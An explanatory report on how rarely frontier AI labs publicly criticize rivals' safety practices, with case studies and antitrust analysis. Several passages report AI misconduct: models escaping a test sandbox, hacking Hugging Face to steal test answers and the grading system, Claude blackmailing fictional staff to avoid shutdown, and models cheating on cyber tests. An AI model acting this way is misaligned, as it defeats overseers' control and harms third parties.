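# Why frontier AI developers rarely criticize rival labs' safety practices in public

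## What counts as public criticism of a rival's safety practices?

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The heads of these companies openly say that their technology could do enormous harm. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five of the companies, collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has spoken of "civilization destruction". Despite these warnings, they have a reputation for rarely criticizing careless competitors by name in public. That reputation may be wrong, and checking it requires agreeing on who the labs are, what an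 outsider can know of their conduct, and which remarks count as criticism.

### The developers

Five American companies form the core of the group at the end of 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They or their parent companies are also the defendants in the lawsuit. After merging with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*) and SpaceXSI in October. The second change followed President Trump's call for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. This section uses the name xAI because it is still the least confusing.

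Definitions of a frontier developer differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes companies that train frontier systems from scratch or significantly extend them. It calls a system frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one must also have $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, has outside experts grade the labs, covers nine companies: the five above, plus Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China and Mistral from France. The institute chose them partly to cover three continents,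 and it kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten when it made its selection.

Several of the American companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and commit to at least three years of financial support. It must also acknowledge publicly that such models carry serious risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biological risk, cyber risk, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The Forum also circulates information among its members, but its entry criteria don't require them to judge one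 another in public.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders know a lab's safety practices mostly through documents that the lab itself writes. The most familiar is the system card, which a lab publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. California now requires part of this. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, obliges developers to publish a transparency report on their models. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, notes that a developer may put all of this in its system card.

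A safety framework is a standing policy that covers more than one model. In it, the developer names dangerous levels of capability, commits to testing whether a model has reached them, and states what it will do if one has. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often the developer tests, and in whether the final remedy is to pause development or delete the model.

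Developers' safety frameworks are public, but tracking changes to them takes work. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. In 64 percent of cases, a reader of that account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 percent on a lenient standard that accepted vague mentions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. They also depend heavily on whether a vague mention counts as telling the reader about a change.

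Risk reports, in which a lab explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why its safeguards suffice, reach the public less reliably. Labs now use some of their most capable models internally to automate their own research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that few outsiders have any oversight of this. Under SB 53, large developers assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send the results to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The CalMatters digest of the bill describes a confidential channel for submitting them.

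Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, such as a loss of control of a model that causes injury. They have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. At the federal level, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force only began arranging for incident reports in October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and the plaintiffs in the California lawsuit allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its AI agents had broken out of a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform.

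Much about labs' safety practices is hidden from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a model thief would want. It also acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to distinguish labs with poor practices from labs that disclose little. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can rarely tell from published results exactly what the test conditions were, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

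Like other outsiders, a rival can see that a competitor published no system card but not whether the competitor ran the safety tests. Public criticism therefore tends to be about documentation.

### Six forms of criticism

Public criticism here means a statement, open to anyone, that faults another lab's safety practices and either names the lab or makes it plainly identifiable. These statements vary greatly in how far they commit the speaker's company. The table lists examples roughly from most to least committed, using two invented labs, Alder and Birch.

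| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Company statement naming a rival | Alder writes on its website: "Birch released its new model without testing it for biological risks. That was a mistake." |
| Executive naming a rival | Alder's chief executive tells a podcast host that Birch's security would not stop a determined thief. |
| Employee's personal post | An Alder researcher, whose profile says her opinions are her own, posts that Birch's system card omits the results she would look for first. |
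| Criticism without a name | Alder's blog regrets that "some developers" now release models before outside testers have finished. |
| Published test of a rival's model | Alder sends Birch's model 400 requests for help with cyberattacks and publishes the share it refused. |
| Private criticism, lobbying or litigation | Alder's lobbyist tells a senator's aide that Birch cut its testing short. |

When a chief executive attacks a rival from a personal account, the attack belongs with executive statements rather than employees' posts, because readers will take it as the company's view. Criticism that names no one is public criticism only if an informed reader can work out the target. If Alder criticizes an unnamed lab for releasing a model early in the month, and Birch is the only lab that did so, the criticism counts. The same test applies to boasts. "We are the only lab that lets outsiders test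 every model" implies that every other lab falls short, but it would be a stretch to call it criticism of any particular lab. Amodei's remark, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it was encouraging to see "our peers come around to the same positions" is vaguer still, since it can be read as a compliment or as a reminder that the peers were late.

The published test is hard to rank. It names both Alder and Birch, but Alder may leave readers to draw the conclusion without ever writing that Birch is at fault. Court filings are usually public, but they belong with lobbying because the company is asking a judge for a ruling rather than warning the public. An anonymous briefing to a journalist also belongs among the private forms, even if the accusation is published, because no one publicly takes responsibility for it.

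### Safety practices and other targets

A lab's safety practices are what it does to find and limit the harm its models could do. They include testing, safeguards, security, release decisions, and what the lab publishes about them. Labs also attack one another over many other things, such as product quality, price, political influence, and profit motives, but those attacks are not criticism of safety practices.

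The distinction is hard to apply. Suppose Alder's chief executive says, "Birch rushed its companion chatbot out to teenagers because it needed the revenue before its share sale." The executive is criticizing a product and alleging a motive, but also alleging a careless release decision, which is a safety practice. A workable test is to remove the motive and see whether a checkable claim about a safety practice remains. Here "Birch rushed its companion chatbot out to teenagers" remains, and someone could check how long Birch tested it. If the executive had said only that Birch cares about nothing but revenue, no such claim would remain.

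Real remarks are often harder to classify. In an interview with VandeHei (2026), published as *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, the head of a European AI company accused OpenAI and Anthropic of a "big lie" about safety. An accusation of lying is about honesty, and it becomes criticism of a practice only when the speaker says which test or safeguard fell short. After receiving a failing grade in the index, Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that it was a risk to have a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral didn't name any of those companies, and its argument about oversight also supports its own business of releasing models whose weights anyone can download.

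People also disagree about what counts as safety. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on user privacy, watermarking and military contracts, as well as on their tests for dangerous abilities. Its broad definition captures more safety criticism between labs than one limited to catastrophic risk. Criticism of privacy practices or military work is best left out unless the speaker ties it to a specific safeguard, because otherwise the category would include many of the industry's political quarrels.

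### Why a competitor's opinion might matter

A rival's criticism can add to the grades outside experts already give the labs, mainly because the rival does the same work. Its researchers have run the same kinds of tests, so they can often tell from a system card whether the testers tried hard to draw out a dangerous ability or gave up early, which few journalists could do. Some of them have also worked at the company in question. For example, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026) reports that former OpenAI researchers, including Amodei and his sister, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over safety and the direction of AI development. However, what former employees know soon goes out of date, and they may not be free to share it.

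Alder's criticism of Birch is open to suspicion because Alder gains when Birch looks bad. Brundage and colleagues distrust labs that assess themselves, because a company under pressure to release has reason to be lenient. A lab that assesses its rival has reason to be harsh. Even general warnings about AI now raise this suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the two companies stood to gain, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that large AI companies could use safety as a pretext for rules that favour them. 정 reports that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, and that Anthropic's about tripled, to $3.53 million. The spending explains why a listener might discount the warnings, though it does not show that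 they are insincere.

How much to discount a rival's criticism depends on its form. If Alder publishes its 400 requests, anyone with access to Birch's model can send them again, so Alder's motives matter less, though they could still have influenced which tests it ran and which results it published. The chief executive's remark about Birch's security, however, rests on his word about something he probably cannot see.

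### Three explanations for the restraint

Labs sometimes say nothing about a rival's safety practices because they do not know about them. When a lab does know and still says nothing, people offer three explanations.

The legal explanation is that company lawyers advise against criticizing rivals publicly. They may fear antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that harm competition and restricts what dominant firms do on their own. They may also fear that the rival will sue over a false or misleading statement. If this is the main cause, the advice would affect official company statements most, and labs would speak more freely where the facts are well documented and the legal risk is small.

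According to the reputational explanation, criticizing a rival hurts the critic's reputation more than it helps. The rival may respond by pointing out the critic's own failings, or the public may conclude that the whole industry is dangerous and trust the critic less too. If so, we would expect the labs with the most to hide to be the quietest, and criticism to continue in private.

The third explanation is that researchers in this small field often change employers, so the people best able to judge a rival's work have friends there and may want a job there later. This should deter researchers more than chief executives, and should matter less between labs that seldom hire from each other.

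The predictions overlap because a cautious lawyer and a cautious press office will often both advise saying nothing. The predictions differ most for employees' personal posts, which carry the least legal risk for the company but the worst social consequences for the person who writes them.

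## How often do labs criticize each other, and in what form?

Measuring the labs' restraint would require counting both their public criticisms of one another and the occasions for criticism, such as a careless release or an accident. Ten criticisms in a year would be a lot if there had been twelve such occasions, but few if there had been three hundred. The cases below are selected prominent examples from July 2025 to December 2026, so they are better evidence of the forms criticism takes than of how common it is.

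### xAI's missing system card

The most straightforward criticism came from two researchers in July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, a new version of its chatbot, without a system card. Grok had also just called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic abuse. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, began his response on X by writing, "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor". He said competition was not the point and called the affair "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

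Barak complained that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities and that its chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He described its "companion mode" as an attempt to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependency on chatbots. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek as labs that do publish system cards, which made his post harder to dismiss as an advertisement for OpenAI.

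Samuel Marks, who does similar work at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major labs. He admitted that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, since both had recently released models without immediately publishing system cards. But he wrote that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not.

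Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. His reply did not answer the main complaint, which was the missing system card. Neither critic knew what xAI had tested privately. Barak acknowledged this when he wrote that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Marks was less careful, because many readers would take his last remark to mean that xAI had tested nothing, a claim Hendrycks could deny without publishing any results.

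People who hold back criticism seldom explain why, but Barak's opening excuse suggests he worried that readers would attribute his criticism to his employer's interests. Other researchers may have had the same worry and posted nothing.

### Faulting companies without naming them

Chief executives can be just as harsh as Barak when they don't name the companies they criticize. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that some AI companies had shown "a disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children in today's models". He doubted that these companies would have the will or the ability to deal with harder problems, such as models that act against their makers' intentions. At the end of the same discussion, he added that "the least responsible players" fight regulation most strongly.

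Amodei accused "some AI companies" of negligence towards the sexualization of children, a serious charge about a safeguard, but he gave no company, model or date. An informed reader could draw up a short list, but the phrase means at least two companies, and none of those listed has to answer. So this barely qualifies as public criticism of a rival. He was also addressing lawmakers more than the companies, since he went on to argue that only legislation would solve the problem.

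Amodei was more specific about his own company. He described an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. He added that other major developers' models often did the same, which spreads the fault across the industry.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also prefers not to name rivals. He said that "some of our competitors" describe today's systems as having the intelligence of a PhD, and called this "nonsense". Futurism interpreted the remark as a criticism of OpenAI, but it concerns exaggerated claims about what AI can do, not safety practices. This is the only case here with a critic from Google DeepMind, and no case has one from Meta.

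### The "safety theater" memo

Amodei was far blunter about a named rival when writing to his own staff. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon said it would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and on the same day OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, and The Information, a technology news site, published it the following Wednesday. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives many of the memo's details.

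OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", with a "safety layer" on top. Amodei estimated that such measures are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He offered no way to measure those percentages, but he argued that a model cannot determine whether a human will review a decision before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people concerned gave their consent. He also argued that refusals are unreliable, and that a user can often get around them by giving the model false information about the data.

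Much of the rest was about motives and character. Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump, and that OpenAI's staff were "sort of a gullible bunch". He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). But the memo also made a detailed argument about OpenAI's safeguards, which anyone who builds models could dispute point by point. That argument goes further into why a rival's safeguards might fail than any other remark by a chief executive collected here. The memo was internal, although Amodei must have known that a message to 2,000 people might leak.

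On March 5 Amodei apologized "for the tone" and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". His wording leaves it unclear whether he was withdrawing the technical argument or only the insults. He had lost some sympathy even among people who sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon, who pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

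Nolan reports that Altman responded by saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. This response did not address whether the safeguards work. OpenAI had already tightened the contract before the memo leaked, under pressure from its employees and the public. In the same week that the two chief executives were trading insults, OpenAI's head of US national security policy said the company was working to get the "supply chain risk" label removed from Anthropic.

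### Complaints about too much caution

The feud was still going in June, when Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) described a "bitter battle" between the two companies. But executives at other companies who criticized Anthropic by name in 2026 often complained that it was too cautious.

In April, Anthropic was restricting its model Claude Mythos to a small group of organizations while warning of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). His remark was mostly about Anthropic's motive, but he also objected to the restricted release. He thought Anthropic should have let more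 people use the model, and he said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. Altman was publicly criticizing a named rival's safety practice, which is supposed to be rare, but he wasn't accusing Anthropic of carelessness.

Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reported in the same month that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric.

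Microsoft is also a member of the Frontier Model Forum. On July 15 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to engineers working on Copilot, the company's AI assistant. The newsletter Main Street AI reports that he called Anthropic's model "editorially controlled" and said its refusals made no sense. Refusals are a safeguard, so this too counts as criticism of a safety practice, although he made it to engineers rather than to the public.

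In October Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). The two companies disagreed about what the law should be, and neither criticized the other's tests or safeguards.

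Musk is less guarded than any of them, but his attacks are mostly about things other than safety practices. In February 2026 he called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil", a charge too vague to check, according to the satirical newsletter SiliconSnark's *This Week in Snark* (2026). His lawsuit against OpenAI, which Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted had just gone to trial, concerned the company's conversion to a for-profit business. In May, while the case was still in court, he could easily have attacked Anthropic's training, because the company had said that internet text about evil AI initially taught Claude to act deceptively. Instead, Musk suggested that he might be partly to blame himself, without explaining how (Fortune, 2026).

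Two other criticisms of Anthropic accuse it of neither excessive caution nor skipping precautions. In one, from June 2026, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that its governance was untested. A company's governance determines who can overrule whom. It affects safety but is not itself a test or a safeguard, so his objection is a borderline case of criticizing safety practices.

Late in the year Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, attacked Anthropic's policy on model welfare, which aims to protect AI models in case they can suffer. TechSpot (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* that he called such protection "very dangerous". He argued that models will be very hard to control if their developers tell them in training that their welfare matters. This is a clear exception to the restraint, because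 a senior executive said in public that an identifiable lab's practice makes AI less safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's rivals had an unusually good opportunity to criticize it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had removed their standard safety measures for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol (then its newest public model) and an unreleased model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Reuters, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dates the start of the escape to July 9 and the attack to July 11. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

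Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

A rival would have taken little risk by calling this a failure, because OpenAI had confirmed the basic facts. A rival could also have asked whether the model's hacking abilities were "critical". OpenAI had said in its safety framework that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Safety experts soon argued that the attack met the definition of "critical". Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, asked OpenAI whether it agreed and got no answer.

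People outside the labs did press OpenAI. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that the company should share "far more details". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, posted 13 points for OpenAI to look into, including whether the two models had colluded.

Among people at competing developers, John Schulman came closest to criticism. He helped found OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a post on X, he asked for a detailed transcript to find out whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether the agents under it had drifted from its values. His request implied that OpenAI had disclosed too little, but he did not call the company careless. OpenAI promised to publish a technical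 report after completing its review, and published two in late August, according to Kahn (2026).

Anthropic's Logan Graham treated the break-in as a warning to everyone. According to jitendra.co, a personal blog, he told his team to "remember this moment" as the first true AI safety incident and said they had seen models capable of breaking out of containment over the previous six months. The blog also cites test results from the UK's AI Security Institute that same week, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs on cybersecurity tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. Anthropic could have boasted that its model cheated less, but its rate was still too high to make that an impressive claim.

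Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* quotes Hugging Face, OpenAI, the British institute and a US congressman, but no rival lab. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did speak up around that time, but in support of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to analyze the attack because leading American models had refused to help. Open models were also under political pressure in Washington, and a coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter defending them. Platformer reports that Musk gave the letter his "full support" and Zuckerberg called open source "a positive and important force". So part of the industry was using the episode to criticize restrictive safeguards, while OpenAI's failure to contain its models got less attention.

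Hugging Face, the victim, was forgiving too. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would have made an angry statement from a competitor look odd. However, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Delangue's business benefits when open models become more prominent, and that he was eager to present the Chinese model as the hero of the story.

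Soon after one lab lost control of its models, many people at its competitors responded by joining its staff in signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines. According to Astral Codex Ten, the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg had not signed by the time of the post.

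If an Anthropic executive had denounced OpenAI on July 22, it would have been embarrassing within two weeks. The week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organizations during testing, as PBS reported. Someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they did not technically escape, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Gizmodo suggests that these hacks might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not come forward first. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists Meta's models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

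### Opposite decisions about a pause

The same two companies could easily have clashed again in August. Anthropic said on a Friday that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its new report. The next Tuesday, OpenAI paused some of its own work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

Axios called this a "standoff" in which OpenAI had backed down first, but it quoted neither company criticizing the other. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Each company was defending its own decision. Altman's remark could be read as implying that Anthropic was ignoring a danger, and Anthropic's that OpenAI's guardrails were worse, but by that standard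 almost any safety announcement would count as criticism of a rival.

By September 1, Anthropic had also temporarily paused some of its training, according to Kahn. Gloating in August would therefore also have looked bad in hindsight, whichever company did it.

### "As if it had happened to them"

The clearest example of restraint came in September, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve its models more slowly. He gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons; the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading them, and that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents "could have caused catastrophic damage".

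He named OpenAI and described what went wrong, but declined to blame it. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that every frontier company had a duty "to act as if OAI-HF [the attack] had happened to them".

He may have meant it. Three labs had reported incidents of this kind, so the problem probably extended beyond OpenAI, and it would have been false to tell the other labs they were safe. A less flattering explanation is that he couldn't attack OpenAI without inviting questions about Anthropic's own three victims. The essay fits both explanations, and both may be true. His apology in March may also have made him more cautious about attacking OpenAI, but that is a guess.

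In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the commentator thezvi makes a respectable argument against punishing labs for disclosing accidents, because companies should be better off for sharing more information. He adds that a company deserves no credit for a disclosure it was forced to make. OpenAI's case is mixed because it identified its own models as the source of the attack, but only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it and reported it to law enforcement.

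The argument supports being lenient about the admission, but it doesn't rule out asking why the company took days to notice that its models had escaped. Amodei could have asked both companies that. Instead he proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, committed Anthropic to doing so, and called on governments to require it of the others. That put pressure on OpenAI without accusing it of anything. According to Stanciuc, Altman promised the same access on the day the essay came out.

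### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by the form of criticism, from most to least committed. The last two rows list occasions when a lab might have criticized a rival but did not.

| Form | Date | Critic | Target | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement naming a rival | – | None in these cases | – | – |
| Executive on an identifiable rival | April 2026 | Altman, OpenAI | Anthropic | Released Mythos too narrowly, as marketing |
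| | July 2026 | Nadella, Microsoft (to engineers) | Anthropic | Model refuses too much |
| | Late 2026 | Suleyman, Microsoft | Anthropic | Model-welfare policy makes AI harder to control |
| Individual researcher's statement | July 2025 | Barak, OpenAI | xAI | No system card, weak safeguards |
| | July 2025 | Marks, Anthropic | xAI | No record of safety testing |
| | June 2026 | Achiam, OpenAI | Anthropic | Untested governance |
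| | July 2026 | Schulman, Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Too little detail about the break-in |
| Criticism without a name | January 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | "Some AI companies" | Negligence over sexualization of children |
| Private memo, later leaked | February 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | OpenAI | Military safeguards mostly "theater" |
| No criticism | August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other | Opposite decisions about a pause |
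| | September 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | OpenAI | Break-in treated as everyone's problem |

Labs do criticize one another, so the usual claim that they rarely do is too broad. But senior people rarely accuse a named rival in public of taking too little care. Suleyman came close. Altman and Nadella objected to excessive caution, and Amodei made his accusation against OpenAI in a memo to staff. The plainest public accusations of carelessness came from two researchers writing under their own names. Both criticized xAI, where the accusation was easiest to support because it was the only lab in the table that had published no system card for its new model.

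The selection of cases could make the labs look more outspoken than they are. Except in the last two rows, every case was included because it involved criticism, and a lab that says nothing about a rival's poor system card leaves no quotation to collect. The selection could also make the labs look more timid than they are. Their researchers post constantly, and reporters pick up only a few of the posts, so there may be many more criticisms like Barak's. An official statement about a rival could also appear in a technical paper or a submission to a government, and one such statement would be enough to fill the empty first row.

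The choice of companies is also skewed, with OpenAI or Anthropic appearing in every case in the table, partly because reporters like covering their feud. Google DeepMind and Meta may be unusually discreet, or reporters may find their employees' remarks less interesting. A fairer test would start from a list of incidents and major releases, such as the OECD's monitor, and check what every rival said about each one.

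## Does antitrust law stop labs from criticizing each other?

The main US law against anticompetitive agreements does not stop a lab from deciding by itself to criticize a rival, and it might prohibit two labs from promising not to criticize each other. So if antitrust law keeps the labs quiet, it must do so indirectly, for example by making their lawyers nervous about any contact with competitors.

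### How Section 1 of the Sherman Act works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must first prove that at least two parties agreed to something. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls agreement the key element of such a case. The agreement doesn't have to be a written contract. A Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes also counts an "understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors, so a phone call could be enough.

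The plaintiff must also show that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. The word "unreasonably" is not in the statute, but the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that every contract restrains somebody, so a literal reading would outlaw all contracts.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification, because they almost always harm competition. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition.

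The rule is older than the statute. In a 1711 English case, the court upheld a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area where the bakery had operated. Customers lost a possible alternative for a while, but bakeries became easier to sell, which gave people more reason to build one up.

### The engineers' failed safety defence

Under the rule of reason, competitors cannot defend an agreement with just any good reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on bids, the engineer had to argue against them and, if that failed, withdraw. When the government sued in 1972, the society answered that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior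 work and endanger the public.

The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better and safer goods and services, so courts may consider only an agreement's effect on competition. The justices called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm. An industry that considers competition too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

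The ruling leaves a little room for restrictions that protect safety. The court noted that marketing restrictions had been upheld when they protected the public from a harmful product and had no anticompetitive effect. It also accepted that a profession may have ethical rules against deception. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with engineers, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the labs. But he expects a lab's general counsel to worry more about the years of litigation needed to settle the question.

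### One lab criticizes another

Suppose Alder, one of the two invented labs, writes on its website that the other, Birch, released a model without testing it for biological risks. If Alder decided on its own to publish this, there is no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply, even if the post is harsh or drives away Birch's customers. A false claim could create other legal problems for Alder, and a dominant company has to be more careful because Section 2 of the Act restricts what it may do alone to keep a monopoly.

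Altman compared Anthropic's handling of Mythos to selling bomb shelters, and Suleyman called its model-welfare policy dangerous. Neither needed anyone's consent. A lab can also decide on its own to stay silent. The Supreme Court said that an engineer might sensibly refuse to discuss a fee before understanding the job, and that antitrust law does not prohibit such individual choices. The engineers' society broke the law because it made that choice for all its members.

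### Two labs agree on what to say about a third

Now suppose Alder and Birch publish a joint statement that a third lab, Cedar, releases its models before anyone has tested them properly. This time there is an agreement, so a court would have to consider how it affects competition. If the statement is true and customers remain free to draw their own conclusions, the agreement would probably survive the rule of reason, because the statement gives customers useful information about a product. The agreement becomes far riskier if the two labs also threaten a boycott, for example by saying they will refuse to do business with any company that uses Cedar's models.

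The antitrust risk also depends on the audience. The engineers' case mentions the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects competitors who jointly try to influence the government. The doctrine began with a 1961 case about railroads that had run a publicity campaign against truckers to get favourable laws, in which the Supreme Court found no antitrust violation. Alder and Birch could probably rely on the doctrine if they wrote to a Senate committee about Cedar's poor security, but they would have a weaker claim to it if they sent the same letter to Cedar's biggest customers.

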